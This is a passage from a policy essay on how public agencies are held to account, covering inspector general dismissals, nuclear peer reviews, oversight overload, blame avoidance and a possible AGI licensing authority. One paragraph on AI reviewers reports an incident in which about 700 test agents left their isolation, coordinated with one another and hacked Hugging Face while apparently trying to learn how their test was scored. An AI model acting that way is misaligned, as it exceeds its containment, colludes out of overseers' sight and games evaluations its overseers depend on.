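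In 2022 Congress therefore tightened the rules for removing an inspector general. Since 2008 the President had been required to give Congress 30 days' notice, and the notice now also had to contain a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". He could not put the inspector general on leave during those 30 days unless he found that the person posed a threat. The acting successor had to tell Congress within 15 days which projects the office had been working on (Congressional Research Service, January 2025).

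On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* reports that each received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", that the agencies then cut off their access to computers and buildings, and that Congress received neither notice nor reasons. Eight of the inspectors general sued, including Robert Storch of the Defense Department.

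In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes wrote, in a ruling quoted by Law & Crime, that it was "obvious" that the President had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the dismissed inspectors general. She reasoned that losing 30 days of work was not the "irreparable harm" required for such an order, and that the President could dismiss them again after giving proper notice if they were reinstated. She put off the remaining questions, including whether they were owed money, until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*.

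That decision, in June 2026, did not settle the matter because it concerned a for-cause clause. The law on inspectors general lets the president dismiss them for any reason, as long as he explains it in time. The government can argue that even this requirement burdens his power, and the inspectors general can reply that a duty to explain takes no control away from him. In July 2026 Reyes told both sides to prepare their requests for a final judgment. In a case brought by a dismissed prosecutor, another federal judge held that Congress may restrict the dismissal of "inferior officers", according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*. It is open to dispute whether that category includes a Senate-confirmed inspector general.

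Congress had left the President in full control of these posts and asked only that he explain any use of that control beforehand. He gave no explanation, and the only consequence so far has been a lawsuit that may end in back pay. This is close to what Schedler meant by answerability without enforcement.

The offices stayed open, and the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) issued the usual half-yearly report for April to September 2025 under an acting head. But the number of reports does not show how many investigations an acting inspector general decided not to open, and those who kept their posts now know how quickly they could lose them. The President is in charge of the departments that these officials examine. Once he can remove them without giving a reason, Congress cannot tell whether a mild report means that a department behaved well or that its examiner was afraid. His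 control over the examiners then destroys the value of their reports as accounts of what the departments did, even if the reports are on time.

Making examiners impossible to dismiss would also be a mistake. Charles Edwards, a former acting inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, pleaded guilty in 2022 to a scheme to steal government software. Someone must have the power to remove an examiner like him, and it matters a great deal who holds that power.

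| Examiner | Who appoints | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general of a large department | The President, with the Senate's consent | The President, for any reason, after notice to Congress |
| Inspector general of an agency run by a board | Usually the board | Two-thirds of the board |
| Inspector general of the Postal Service | The postal governors | Seven of the nine governors, and only for cause |
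| Head of GAO | The President, from a congressional commission's suggestions, with the Senate's consent | Congress, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for listed causes |
| Member of the European Court of Auditors | The member states' governments, after consulting the European Parliament | The EU's Court of Justice, at the auditors' own request |

The Congressional Research Service (2024) is the source for the rules on boards and the Postal Service. These rules make it harder to dismiss an inspector general, but they still leave the decision to the people under examination. The last two arrangements in the table give that decision to others, and they are the better model for any agency with dangerous secrets. GAO has not applied this principle to itself, since the head of GAO appoints its inspector general.

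Even a well-protected examiner eventually has to be replaced. Gene Dodaro's fifteen-year term as head of GAO ended in December 2025, and his deputy took over as acting head. A commission must suggest at least three possible successors to the President, who can ask for more.

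## Peer review missions and expert panels

An auditor can check whether the food agency carried out all its inspections, but may not know whether those inspections could catch a faulty pasteuriser. Another country's chief dairy inspector would know. She could ask why the agency trusted the dairy's own temperature log, and she would recognise a weak answer because she has had to solve the same problem at home. Legislators, by contrast, often don't know what to ask after a technical reply.

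Bovens would call a group of such inspectors a professional forum, which judges an agency by the standards of its field. Unlike most legislators, its members know how other agencies do the same job, but they tend to take the aims of the field for granted. A panel of nuclear regulators will ask whether a country supervises its reactors properly, but probably not whether it should have built them.

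Such a panel's verdict seldom binds anyone. Voters did not choose its members, and few governments would accept a foreign team that could order a regulator to change its rules, because that team would control the regulator. Agencies can be open with their peers partly because peers cannot punish them directly, though they can damage an agency's reputation.

### How a nuclear peer review works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that writes nuclear safety standards, has offered peer reviews under the name Integrated Regulatory Review Service since 2006. A mission examines a country's regulator and the laws behind it, not the safety of particular reactors. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018) sets out the procedure.

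Missions take place at the invitation of the government, which usually asks two or three years ahead and agrees the scope with the IAEA. The government may ask to leave out particular agencies or facilities, but if it leaves out too much, the IAEA will call the result a limited review.

The regulator then assesses itself by answering a long set of questions based on the IAEA's standards, which can take nine months or more. It drafts a plan to correct the faults it has found and sends everything to the reviewers at least two months before they arrive. The IAEA can postpone the visit if the material is too poor to review.

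The IAEA chooses the team in consultation with the host. A team typically has 12 to 21 experts, mostly senior regulators from other countries, and nobody from the host country may take part.

During a visit of about two weeks, the team reads documents, interviews officials and watches inspectors at work. Reviewers prefer to talk to the regulated companies without the regulator in the room. However, the host's liaison officer normally attends the team's meeting at the end of each day, so the host hears criticisms while the reviewers are still forming them.

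The team writes a recommendation where the country falls short of an IAEA requirement, and a suggestion where it could do better in other ways. It also records good practices for other countries to copy. A mission to the United States in 2010 produced 2 recommendations, 20 suggestions and 25 good practices, according to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC.

The host can correct factual errors in the draft but cannot rewrite the recommendations. For the first 90 days after the IAEA sends the final report, only the host can decide to circulate it more widely. The IAEA then publishes it unless the government asks to keep it restricted.

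The country alone decides whether to carry out the recommendations. The IAEA encourages it to invite a follow-up mission two to four years later, when reviewers mark each recommendation as open or closed. They may close a recommendation that the country has not finished carrying out if they are confident it will finish.

The host therefore has a say at almost every stage, including whether the review happens. In return, the IAEA hopes the host will be candid. Its team leaders tell the host at the first meeting that the mission is not an inspection or an audit.

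### When a bad result costs money

Countries also review one another through the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its members cannot decline an evaluation. Assessors from other governments grade a country's laws against forty recommendations. They separately grade how well the system works in practice, for example whether prosecutors secure convictions for money laundering. The member governments then meet to debate and adopt the report, which the task force publishes.

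A country with poor grades usually has about a year to improve. If it doesn't do enough, the task force may put it on a public "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. The task force cannot fine anyone, but foreign banks may respond to a listing by checking payments from the country more closely or dropping customers there. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

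South Africa received a critical evaluation from the Financial Action Task Force in 2021. Its parliament amended several laws in late 2022, when the country was already close to being grey-listed, but the task force listed it anyway in February 2023. South Africa came off the list in October 2025, after carrying out 22 agreed actions. A nuclear regulator that ignores its reviewers faces no comparable pressure.

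The task force can't order a legislature to act, but the threat of listing can get laws changed, so it comes closer to controlling governments than most expert bodies do. The penalty is crude because it falls on importers and on families who receive money from abroad, few of whom had anything to do with the failings. It also gives governments a reason to hide weaknesses from the assessors and to pass laws mainly to improve their grades. The task force grades results separately to expose laws that have no effect in practice.

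### Japan's regulator in 2007

Before 2011, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's nuclear power plants. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* describes NISA as part of the agency within the ministry that planned the country's energy supply. The minister in charge of both agencies signed the reactor licences.

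Japan invited a peer review in 2007. Ten experts from nine countries, led by André-Claude Lacoste, the head of the French nuclear regulator, visited for six days in June. At the government's request, they looked only at the regulation of nuclear power plants and left out protection against radiation. Their findings are in the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007).

| What the reviewers found | What they asked for |
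|---|---|
| NISA was attached to the agency that promoted nuclear energy | A suggestion that the law could show NISA's independence more clearly |
| NISA's duties overlapped with those of the Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body | A recommendation to clarify the two roles |
| The law let inspectors carry out inspections only at certain times | A recommendation that they have the authority to inspect at any time |
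| No law covered accidents more severe than the plants' designs allowed for | A suggestion to "continue to develop" a systematic approach |
| Incidents at foreign plants had usually not led to changes in Japan | A recommendation to check that companies learn from other plants |

The main recommendation about NISA's role therefore concerned its relationship with the Nuclear Safety Commission, which checked NISA's licensing work a second time and wrote the guides that NISA used to judge applications. The reviewers thought responsibilities had become "intertwined", and wanted NISA to take the lead in developing safety rules.

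The reviewers did not object to NISA's place in the ministry. The IAEA's standards required a regulator to be "effectively independent" of bodies that promote nuclear power, and the reviewers concluded that NISA met this test. They noted that the law required the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion. The team could easily verify that this legal duty existed, but in six days it would have struggled to find out what officials did when safety was expensive.

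The reviewers were also mild about Japan's policy on severe accidents. The Japanese authorities considered the plants safe enough because of their accident prevention measures, and let companies decide whether to prepare for severe accidents. The reviewers described this policy plainly, but their five priorities for NISA did not include changing it.

Little seems to have come of the review. Sixteen days after the visit ended, an earthquake caused a fire and a radiation leak at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a nuclear plant the reviewers had visited. NISA stayed in the ministry. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator, later said that Japan had never acted on the finding about inspections (Claims Journal, 2016). The government had still not invited a follow-up mission by March 2011, when a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three of its reactors melted down.

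An IAEA team that visited after the accident advised Japan to preserve "regulatory independence and clarity of roles" in all circumstances. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) claimed that the IAEA had given the same advice in 2007. This was only partly true, because the 2007 team had asked for clearer roles but had been satisfied with NISA's independence.

Japan's parliament set up its own inquiry, which held 900 hours of hearings. In 2012 it concluded that the relationship between NISA and Tokyo Electric Power, the company that ran the plant, amounted to "regulatory capture", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. A captured regulator serves the industry it is supposed to supervise. The 2007 reviewers had thought almost the opposite, that NISA tended to overrule the companies instead of listening to them, and had recommended more trust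 between the two sides. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a regulator can dictate small technical details and still give way on anything expensive, but the reviewers had seen only the first kind of behaviour.

The plant would probably not have survived even if Japan had carried out every recommendation, because clearer roles and freer inspections would not have raised the sea wall. In 2008 Tokyo Electric Power's engineers calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible, far above what the plant could withstand, but the company gave NISA the figure only days before the accident. A follow-up mission would have examined NISA's rules and not the company's calculations, though it might have asked why preparation for severe accidents was still voluntary. Economic penalties like those that follow grey-listing could not have improved the 2007 advice, though they might have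 made Japan take it.

### The same advice nine years later

In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission outside the ministry. Another peer review team visited in January 2016, and the IAEA (2016) reported that the new regulator had demonstrated independence and transparency but needed more technical competence. The team's leader, Philippe Jamet, told reporters that inspectors should be free to go anywhere in any plant at any time, much the same advice as in 2007.

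This time Japan acted on the criticism. The regulator's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, publicly accepted it. Parliament amended the law in 2017, and a new inspection system with freer access began in April 2020, a few months after a follow-up mission. The Nuclear Regulation Authority later reported that it was revising other rules to address points from the follow-up.

The reviewers had no more power in 2016 than in 2007, but by 2016 the Fukushima accident had discredited the old system, and the regulator wanted to change it. In 2007 the reviewers had also given the task to NISA, which could not complete it alone because the times of inspections were set by law, which only parliament could change. Peer review worked here much as Papadopoulos thought journalism works, with one body providing the knowledge and another the power. Japan might have reformed its inspections after Fukushima without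 the second mission, but the mission gave it a specific proposal and a date on which outsiders would return to check.

Britain's record suggests that a country can act on a mission's advice without a disaster to prompt it. Britain hosted a mission in 2019, and a follow-up team closed 19 of the 24 recommendations in January 2024, according to the British government's page on *Nuclear and radiological safety*. This figure shares some weaknesses with the recommendation rates that auditors publish.

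### The reviewers of AI

AI has no established system in which one country's regulators review another's. Its nearest counterparts mostly examine companies or summarise research.

The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the European Commission, which supervises general-purpose AI models. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert". The Commission can then demand information from the company, test the model and, if necessary, restrict it. The panel has none of these powers, and the Commission does not have to act on an alert. Few other expert bodies in AI, however, advise an authority with such strong powers.

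The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel covers only non-military uses of AI. Its yearly report summarises existing research and may inform policy but not prescribe it. A government could therefore learn from the report what scientists know about dangerous capabilities in general, but not what a company recently found in its own laboratory.

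Embedded evaluators could get much closer to that kind of information. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Like the Dutch oversight boards, these evaluators might question a decision before the company makes it, but they might also come to share the company's outlook.

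In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. A legislative committee would have found it very hard to establish this by questioning executives.

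| | Who chooses the reviewers | What they can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Published research, and information that the Commission may request from companies for it | Its own advice, but not companies' confidential information |
| UN panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Existing research, with no right to enter a company | Its yearly report |
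| Embedded evaluators | The company, unless it gives up the choice | Whatever the company agrees to show | Whatever the company agrees to |
| METR's investigation | No public authority | Evidence of the agents' messages, reasoning and actions | A report under its own name |

Reviewers with more access tend to have less independence. Governments chose the UN panel without asking any company, but its members have no right to see a company's files. Embedded evaluators could see far more, but a pledge has no legal force, and the company could narrow their access when they were about to find something embarrassing. METR published its findings on the same day that OpenAI published its own report. Readers cannot tell from a published report how much freedom its reviewers had, so an agreement guaranteeing reviewers' right to publish would help even a company with nothing to hide.

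### Consent, colleagues and standards

The agencies that most need a review may be the least likely to ask for one. Even a willing host can exclude the most awkward subjects, keep the report restricted or never invite the reviewers back. A legislature could remove most of these choices from an AGI authority by fixing the dates and scope of its reviews in law and having someone outside the authority pick the reviewers. Their findings could remain advisory, so the authority would keep its independence. It might be less candid with reviewers it had not invited, but even the reviewers Japan invited under the voluntary system missed how close NISA was to the industry.

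Peer reviewers also come from a small community. Philippe Jamet gave the closing remarks at the 2007 mission to Japan as an IAEA director, then became a commissioner of the French regulator, which Lacoste used to run, and led the 2016 mission to Japan. In 2024 a team from the same peer review service examined the IAEA's own rules on radiation safety, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024) reported. The people a regulator criticises in a harsh report may review her own agency a few years later. But few people outside this community could do the work, and a returning reviewer may remember what the host failed to do last time.

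The community is probably even tighter in AI. Many of the people who can interpret the behaviour of an advanced model work for the companies that build such models, have worked for them, or depend on them for access. One remedy is to mix experts with outsiders. The Japanese parliament's commission had ten members, including two doctors, a seismologist, a chemist, two lawyers, a journalist and a local resident. The commission reached a much harsher verdict than the nuclear regulators had, although it had the advantage of knowing about the accident.

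Nuclear reviewers can compare a regulator with written requirements that many countries have accepted. No similar agreement exists on how much testing an advanced AI model needs, or on what results would make it safe to release. Two competent teams could therefore examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions. A company or an AGI authority can then dismiss an unwelcome finding as one team's opinion, and an authority that chose its own reviewers could pick the team more likely to approve. Agreed standards would make this harder, but they can give false reassurance, as the test of "effective independence" did in Japan.

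## Too many overseers: overload and blame avoidance

By now the food agency could be answering to a parliamentary committee, an auditor, an inspector general, a court and a team of dairy inspectors from abroad. Each has a good reason to examine it, but adding another examiner can make the agency work worse. The new examiner takes up time that staff would otherwise spend on dairies, and its demands may conflict with those of the others. It also gives the head of the agency one more critic to fear, so she may choose whatever is easiest to defend, even if more people fall ill as a result.

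These problems need different remedies. For example, merging two committees would save the agency time, but the agency's head might fear the merged committee just as much.

### A department with a hundred overseers

Some of the best figures on how much time oversight takes come from the US Department of Homeland Security. Congress created it in 2002 by merging 22 agencies, including the Coast Guard and the Secret Service, but did not merge the committees that oversaw them. According to a statement in the records of the House Rules Committee (2014), various committees did not want to give up power the way cabinet secretaries had.

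In 2004 the 9/11 Commission asked Congress for "a single, principal point of oversight and review", according to Roll Call's *Oversight Confusion Hinders Security Policy* (2011). At the time, 88 committees and subcommittees had some authority over the Department of Homeland Security. The Annenberg Public Policy Center counted 92 in the Congress of 2011–2013, plus 27 caucuses, commissions and other groups.

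The Sunnylands-Aspen Task Force's *Streamlining and Consolidating Congressional Oversight of the U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2013) is an attempt to measure this burden. In those two years, the department's officials attended 289 hearings and more than 4,300 briefings and other meetings with Congress. In 2007 and 2008, the Department of Veterans Affairs, which is similar in size and budget, testified at half as many hearings as Homeland Security and gave less than a tenth as many briefings.

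A hearing takes far more work than the testimony itself. Two or three specialists draft the statement, lawyers review it, the witness rehearses, and afterwards members send written questions. The department estimated that each hearing used a month of one person's working time.

Answering Congress took the Department of Homeland Security 66 work-years in 2009 and cost $10 million. That is a small share of the department's workforce. It employs more than 200,000 people, according to Bazail-Eimil and Miller in *Bennie Thompson has big plans to clean up DHS in 2027*, so 66 full-time staff would be about one in 3,000. The burden probably falls mainly on a few senior officials, because committees want to hear from them and nobody else can make their decisions while they prepare. The department's own office for dealing with Congress supplied several of the task force's figures, and it had an interest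 in large numbers. The count of overseers also needs careful reading, because it includes every subcommittee separately. The 289 hearings involved 28 committees, caucuses and commissions.

Having many overseers may also weaken Congress. Using a survey of federal executives, the political scientists Joshua Clinton, David Lewis and Jennifer Selin found that Congress had less influence over an agency, relative to the White House, when more committees were involved. This is a correlation based on officials' impressions, and agencies with many committees differ from others in other ways. But Michael Chertoff, a former head of the Department of Homeland Security, described to the task force how it could happen: "When many voices speak, it's like no voice speaks." A department that receives conflicting messages can ignore the ones it dislikes.

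Having many overseers doesn't guarantee that any of them is watching. In 2020 the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office circulated reports about journalists to law enforcement officers in Portland, Oregon. *There's just one Department of Homeland Security* (Good Authority, 2021) reports that Congress did little about it, and describes how a new problem can arise without any committee knowing whose job it is to deal with it.

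Reformers have asked for much the same thing since 2004. The 9/11 Commission wanted one permanent committee in each chamber, and the Atlantic Council (2020) repeated the request sixteen years later. The Heritage Foundation's *Politics Over Security* would have allowed six committees in all, on the model of the Department of Defense. The task force also proposed some smaller steps:

- Committees with overlapping claims should share some members.
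- A committee that wants to review a bill after the main committee has finished should have a deadline.
- Congress should pass a general law setting out the department's programmes and priorities, which it had never done.

According to Good Authority, by 2021 Congress had carried out all of the commission's major recommendations except consolidation. Few members want to give up a role in debates about immigration or terrorism, because it helps them win re-election.

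### Demands that cannot all be met

The committees also disagreed about what the department should do. In 2012 four House committees had competing cybersecurity bills. The Homeland Security Committee's bill gave the department power to regulate cybersecurity, while the other three put that authority elsewhere. None of the bills passed both chambers. Fewer hearings would have saved officials time, but they still would not have known which committee to satisfy.

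Koppell developed his idea of multiple accountabilities disorder to describe such conflicts. He studied the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which runs the internet's address directory and decides which endings, such as .com or .info, addresses may have. ICANN began in 1998 as a private non-profit organisation under an agreement with the US Department of Commerce. It therefore had to deal with the American government, other governments, companies that sold addresses, trademark owners and ordinary internet users.

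These groups had different ideas of what an accountable ICANN would do. Many users wanted a vote, and in 2000 ICANN let them elect five members of its board. Others cared more about keeping the directory stable or protecting trademarks, and ICANN soon abandoned the elections. Koppell argued that an organisation in this position tries to satisfy one idea of accountability and then another, and may end up pleasing nobody.

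The case shows the conflict clearly, but it is weaker evidence that the conflict did damage. ICANN was only a few years old, and a new organisation with a single overseer might have struggled too. The directory also kept working throughout. The Internet Governance Project's *ICANN, Inc* later argued that giving the public many chances to comment could displace accountability instead of improving it.

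Conflicting demands may have contributed to a much worse failure at NASA. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, warned that cold weather could stop the rockets' rubber seals from working. They advised against a launch below 53°F (12°C), according to Columbia Magazine. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The shuttle *Challenger* lifted off the next day at 36°F (2°C) and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

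The official inquiry into the Challenger accident blamed managers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, and found that NASA had cut safety programmes while pressure for more flights was growing. Romzek and Dubnick (1987), in *Accountability in the Public Sector*, thought this explanation too narrow. They distinguished four kinds of accountability that an agency uses to manage what others expect of it: legal, political, bureaucratic and professional. In the 1960s NASA had relied heavily on professional accountability, which meant trusting its engineers' judgement. Romzek and Dubnick argued that pursuing political and bureaucratic accountability had since distracted NASA from this strength, and warned that the reforms after the accident could make the problem worse.

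In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, and its crew. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who worked on the official investigation, found strong parallels between the two accidents. In *System Effects*, she describes how decisions by the White House and Congress had turned NASA's technical culture into a "culture of production". Keeping to the schedule helped the agency secure its yearly funding, so it had little time to study a fault that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

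Vaughan also reports that for years before *Challenger*, engineers as well as managers had judged damage to the seals acceptable because earlier flights had returned safely. Managers ignoring engineers is therefore only part of the explanation. The engineers' professional judgement had slowly gone wrong, so giving them more authority might not have been enough.

Romzek and Dubnick also use "accountability" more broadly than Bovens does. Much of the pressure on NASA came from people who controlled its budget, not from people who asked it to explain itself. So the case is better evidence that conflicting control can harm an expert agency than that conflicting questions can. A committee that had only asked NASA about the seals might have helped.

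### How officials avoid blame

An official with plenty of time and one clear set of instructions may still make worse decisions because she fears blame. The political scientist Christopher Hood argues in *The Blame Game* (2011) that people blame an official when they believe that someone has suffered avoidable harm and that the official was responsible. To avoid blame, she can try to change how they see the harm, arrange for someone else to seem responsible, or choose policies that expose her to less blame. The examples below are well-known British cases, followed by what the same behaviour might look like in a public body that approves AI training runs, the long computations that produce new models.

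**Presentation.** During the attacks on New York on 11 September 2001, Jo Moore, an adviser in a British ministry, emailed colleagues that it was "a very good day to get out anything we want to bury". Similarly, the head of the body approving training runs could announce her refusals at a press conference but publish a worrying test result on election day. If a model then misbehaved, she could say that its behaviour was within the range predicted from the tests.

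**Allocation of responsibility.** In 1995, after escapes from two high-security prisons, British home secretary Michael Howard told Parliament that he was responsible for policy and that Derek Lewis, the head of the prison service, was responsible for operations. Howard dismissed Lewis and kept his own job. The body approving training runs could divide responsibility similarly by requiring a safety certificate from an outside laboratory. If the model later proved dangerous, officials could say they had relied on the certificate, and the laboratory's staff could say they had run only the tests they were asked for.

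An agency can avoid blame through its choice of policy. After a gravestone fell and killed a six-year-old boy in Harrogate in 2000, British councils laid thousands of other gravestones flat. Such accidents were very rare, but no council wanted to answer for another. The body approving training runs could write a long checklist and approve anything that passed it, delay every unusual application, or set its threshold so high that it never had to judge the difficult cases.

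A defensive official would examine the dangers on the checklist very thoroughly, because her overseers would ask about those. She would not look for dangers that nobody had listed yet, as a cautious official would.

Hood did not think avoiding blame was always harmful. Fear of blame can lead officials to keep proper records, settle in advance who is responsible for what, or cancel a project that really is too dangerous.

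In an experiment on defensive behaviour published in 1994, Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to judge whether a drug that would help some patients and harm others should be on the market. Participants were warier of admitting a drug to the market than of keeping one already on it, and the gap was larger among those who expected to have to justify their decision. Those people were also more inclined to delay the decision or pass it to somebody else when it would harm someone. The task closely resembles the work of a licensing body, although the participants were not officials and risked only mild embarrassment.

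Surveys of real managers suggest that the behaviour is common. In 2019, Florian Artinger, Sabrina Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer published a survey of 950 managers in a public administration. The managers said that in about a quarter of their most important decisions, they had protected themselves by knowingly choosing an option that was not the best for the organisation. People may underreport this, so the true share could be higher. The survey does not show that fewer overseers would have reduced the behaviour.

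Schillemans and colleagues (2021) came closer to that question by surveying agency chief executives in seven countries. Executives who faced conflicting demands for accountability also reported more attempts by politicians to control them, and put more effort into building support among outside groups. These executives and politicians also spent more time in contact with each other. Conflicting demands may have caused this behaviour, but a controversial agency could also attract both conflicting demands and controlling politicians.

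The research therefore supports each step of the argument better than the argument as a whole. Having to justify a decision can make people defensive, and conflicting demands are associated with strategic behaviour, but nobody seems to have randomly assigned extra overseers to real agencies and measured whether their decisions got worse.

### The case for overlap

In 2011 Lamar Smith, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, defended the many committees overseeing Homeland Security as a "purposeful redundancy". Engineers also value redundancy, and give an aircraft a second hydraulic system in case the first fails. The legal scholar Colin Scott applied the idea to government in *Accountability in the Regulatory State* (2000), arguing that overlapping forums make an agency's accountability depend less on any one of them. For example, a privately run British prison has a government controller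 on site, and an inspectorate, an ombudsman and a board of local volunteers also examine it. If the controller grows too friendly with the company, a prisoner can still complain to the ombudsman.

Schillemans made a similar argument about Dutch agencies that answer to boards and clients as well as to ministers. A ministry may lack the time or knowledge to follow an agency's work, and boards and clients can notice what it misses. They also care about different things than the ministry does, so an agency that has won over its ministry may not have won over its clients.

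Overlapping forums can catch mistakes that a single forum would miss. Suppose three forums each miss 30% of an agency's serious mistakes. If one forum's chance of missing a mistake doesn't depend on whether the others miss it, all three will miss only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. But if they all rely on the same report from the agency, and the mistakes they miss are the ones left out of it, all three will miss the same 30%.

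NASA's layers of safety oversight did not provide useful redundancy. Before each flight, engineers had to defend their risk assessments through four levels of formal, adversarial review. According to Vaughan, every level relied on the same project groups for information, so reviewers kept confirming that the damage was acceptable. The internal safety office could not run its own tests. An outside safety panel was more independent but inspected only occasionally.

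Overlapping oversight worked better at the Department of Homeland Security in March 2026. The department had allegedly forbidden its inspector general to discuss a classified report on airport screening with certain committees. Senator Chuck Grassley raised this at a hearing, and Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's Homeland Security committee, began an inquiry, according to CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report*. A single committee friendly to the department might not have pursued the matter.

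Overlap is a much bigger problem when each forum can stop a decision. Suppose five forums review every training run, and each wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, at least one forum will block about 41% of safe runs (1 − 0.9⁵). Forums that can only ask questions take up the agency's time, but their mistakes can't block a run.

### Telling redundancy from overload

An agency's complaints are a poor guide to whether it has too many overseers, because most organisations would like fewer people to examine them. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that four heads of Homeland Security had called Congress their most important problem in fighting terrorism (The Daily Signal's *Excessive Oversight Harms U.S. Homeland Security* (2014)). Congress might have been wasting their time, or it might have been asking good questions. The complaint is more persuasive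 from a former congressman such as Lee Hamilton, who told the Center for Public Integrity that oversight by numerous committees tends to lack rigour (*Is Congress Failing on Homeland Security Oversight?*).

An agency can also have too many overseers and still get too little oversight. In November 2026 Bennie Thompson, who is likely to chair the House Homeland Security Committee from January, said the Department of Homeland Security had faced too little scrutiny in recent years. His committee had received no briefings, classified or unclassified, about the fallout from that month's disruption to banking, federal communications and air travel. Bazail-Eimil and Miller report that several other committees also plan to investigate the department's immigration enforcement. More investigations will help little, though, if officials can ignore all of them.

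Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart (2008), in *Does Public Accountability Work?*, give four signs of overload:

1. The demands on an agency's time and energy are extraordinarily high.
2. Many of the standards contradict one another.
3. The standards go far beyond good practice, both the agency's own and that of comparable bodies.
4. The standards encourage the agency to pursue the wrong goal or to game the rules.

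The more of these signs an agency shows, the more likely its accountability arrangements are to defeat their purpose. Homeland Security shows the first, at least by comparison with Veterans Affairs, and its committees' rival bills suggest the second. There is less evidence for the other two, though NASA before *Challenger* shows the fourth, because schedule pressure competed with the goal of flying safely.

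These signs describe a whole system, but a legislature usually has to decide about one forum at a time. It could ask whether that forum has its own source of information and whether it asks anything the others don't. In less than a year, five committees held almost a dozen hearings on cybersecurity with Homeland Security officials and sent them dozens of redundant questions. One hearing and a shared record of the answers would have served most of the committees. For a body that approves training runs, a second team that repeats the safety tests would contribute more than a fifth committee that reads the first team's report.

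A legislature could also ask what each forum has found that the others missed. But a forum that has found nothing may still have deterred misconduct, as the prospect of an audit did in the Indonesian villages that Olken studied. Before closing such a forum, the legislature should check whether that forum could have seen anything the others could not.

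## Accounts given after the fact, and decisions that cannot be undone

Whichever forums a legislature keeps, most hear from an agency only after it has acted. In the dairy case, forty people had already fallen ill when the committee met, but its hearing could still do some good. The prospect of a hearing gives officials a reason to be careful (deterrence). The agency can go back to longer visits, and the victims can claim compensation (correction). Officials will know more the next time they plan inspections (learning).

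An official fears a hearing only if she expects the committee to survive a disaster and to have some power over her. Correction is possible only if somebody can repair the harm, and learning is useful only if the agency will face a similar decision again. A food agency can take all of this for granted. If an AGI authority approved a model that did enormous and lasting damage, the harm might be impossible to repair, the authority might never face a similar decision again and, in the worst case, there might be no working parliament to hold the hearing.

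### Why the threat of dismissal may not deter

Economists describe deterrence with a simple inequality. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, start with a state that catches every offender, where a person does something harmful if the gain exceeds the fine. If punishment is uncertain, the person also has to consider how likely it is. Fear of being held to account therefore deters an official who weighs only her own gains and losses if:

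*chance of being held to account × penalty > gain from the act*

This condition does not include the size of the harm, which affects her decision only if the penalty grows with it, and an official can lose her post only once. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses the same difficulty for people who cannot pay for the damage they cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the company can lose no more than it owns.

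The table applies this to two officials. All the figures are invented.

| | Head of the food agency shortens visits | Head of an AGI authority approves a model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the decision causes harm | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that she then loses her post | 60% | 60% |
| What losing it would cost her | £2 million | £2 million |
| **Expected penalty** | **£60,000** | **£60,000** |
| Harm, if it happens | £1.2 million | £600 billion |
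| **Expected harm** | **£60,000** | **£30 billion** |

For the food agency, the threat of dismissal happens to be about right, because the head expects to lose as much as the public does. The head of the AGI authority faces the same expected penalty for a decision that is 500,000 times more harmful. Suppose approving the model is worth £150,000 to her, because ministers want it released and would hold a refusal against her. She will approve it even if she is certain to lose her post after a disaster, because that certainty would raise her expected penalty only to £100,000.

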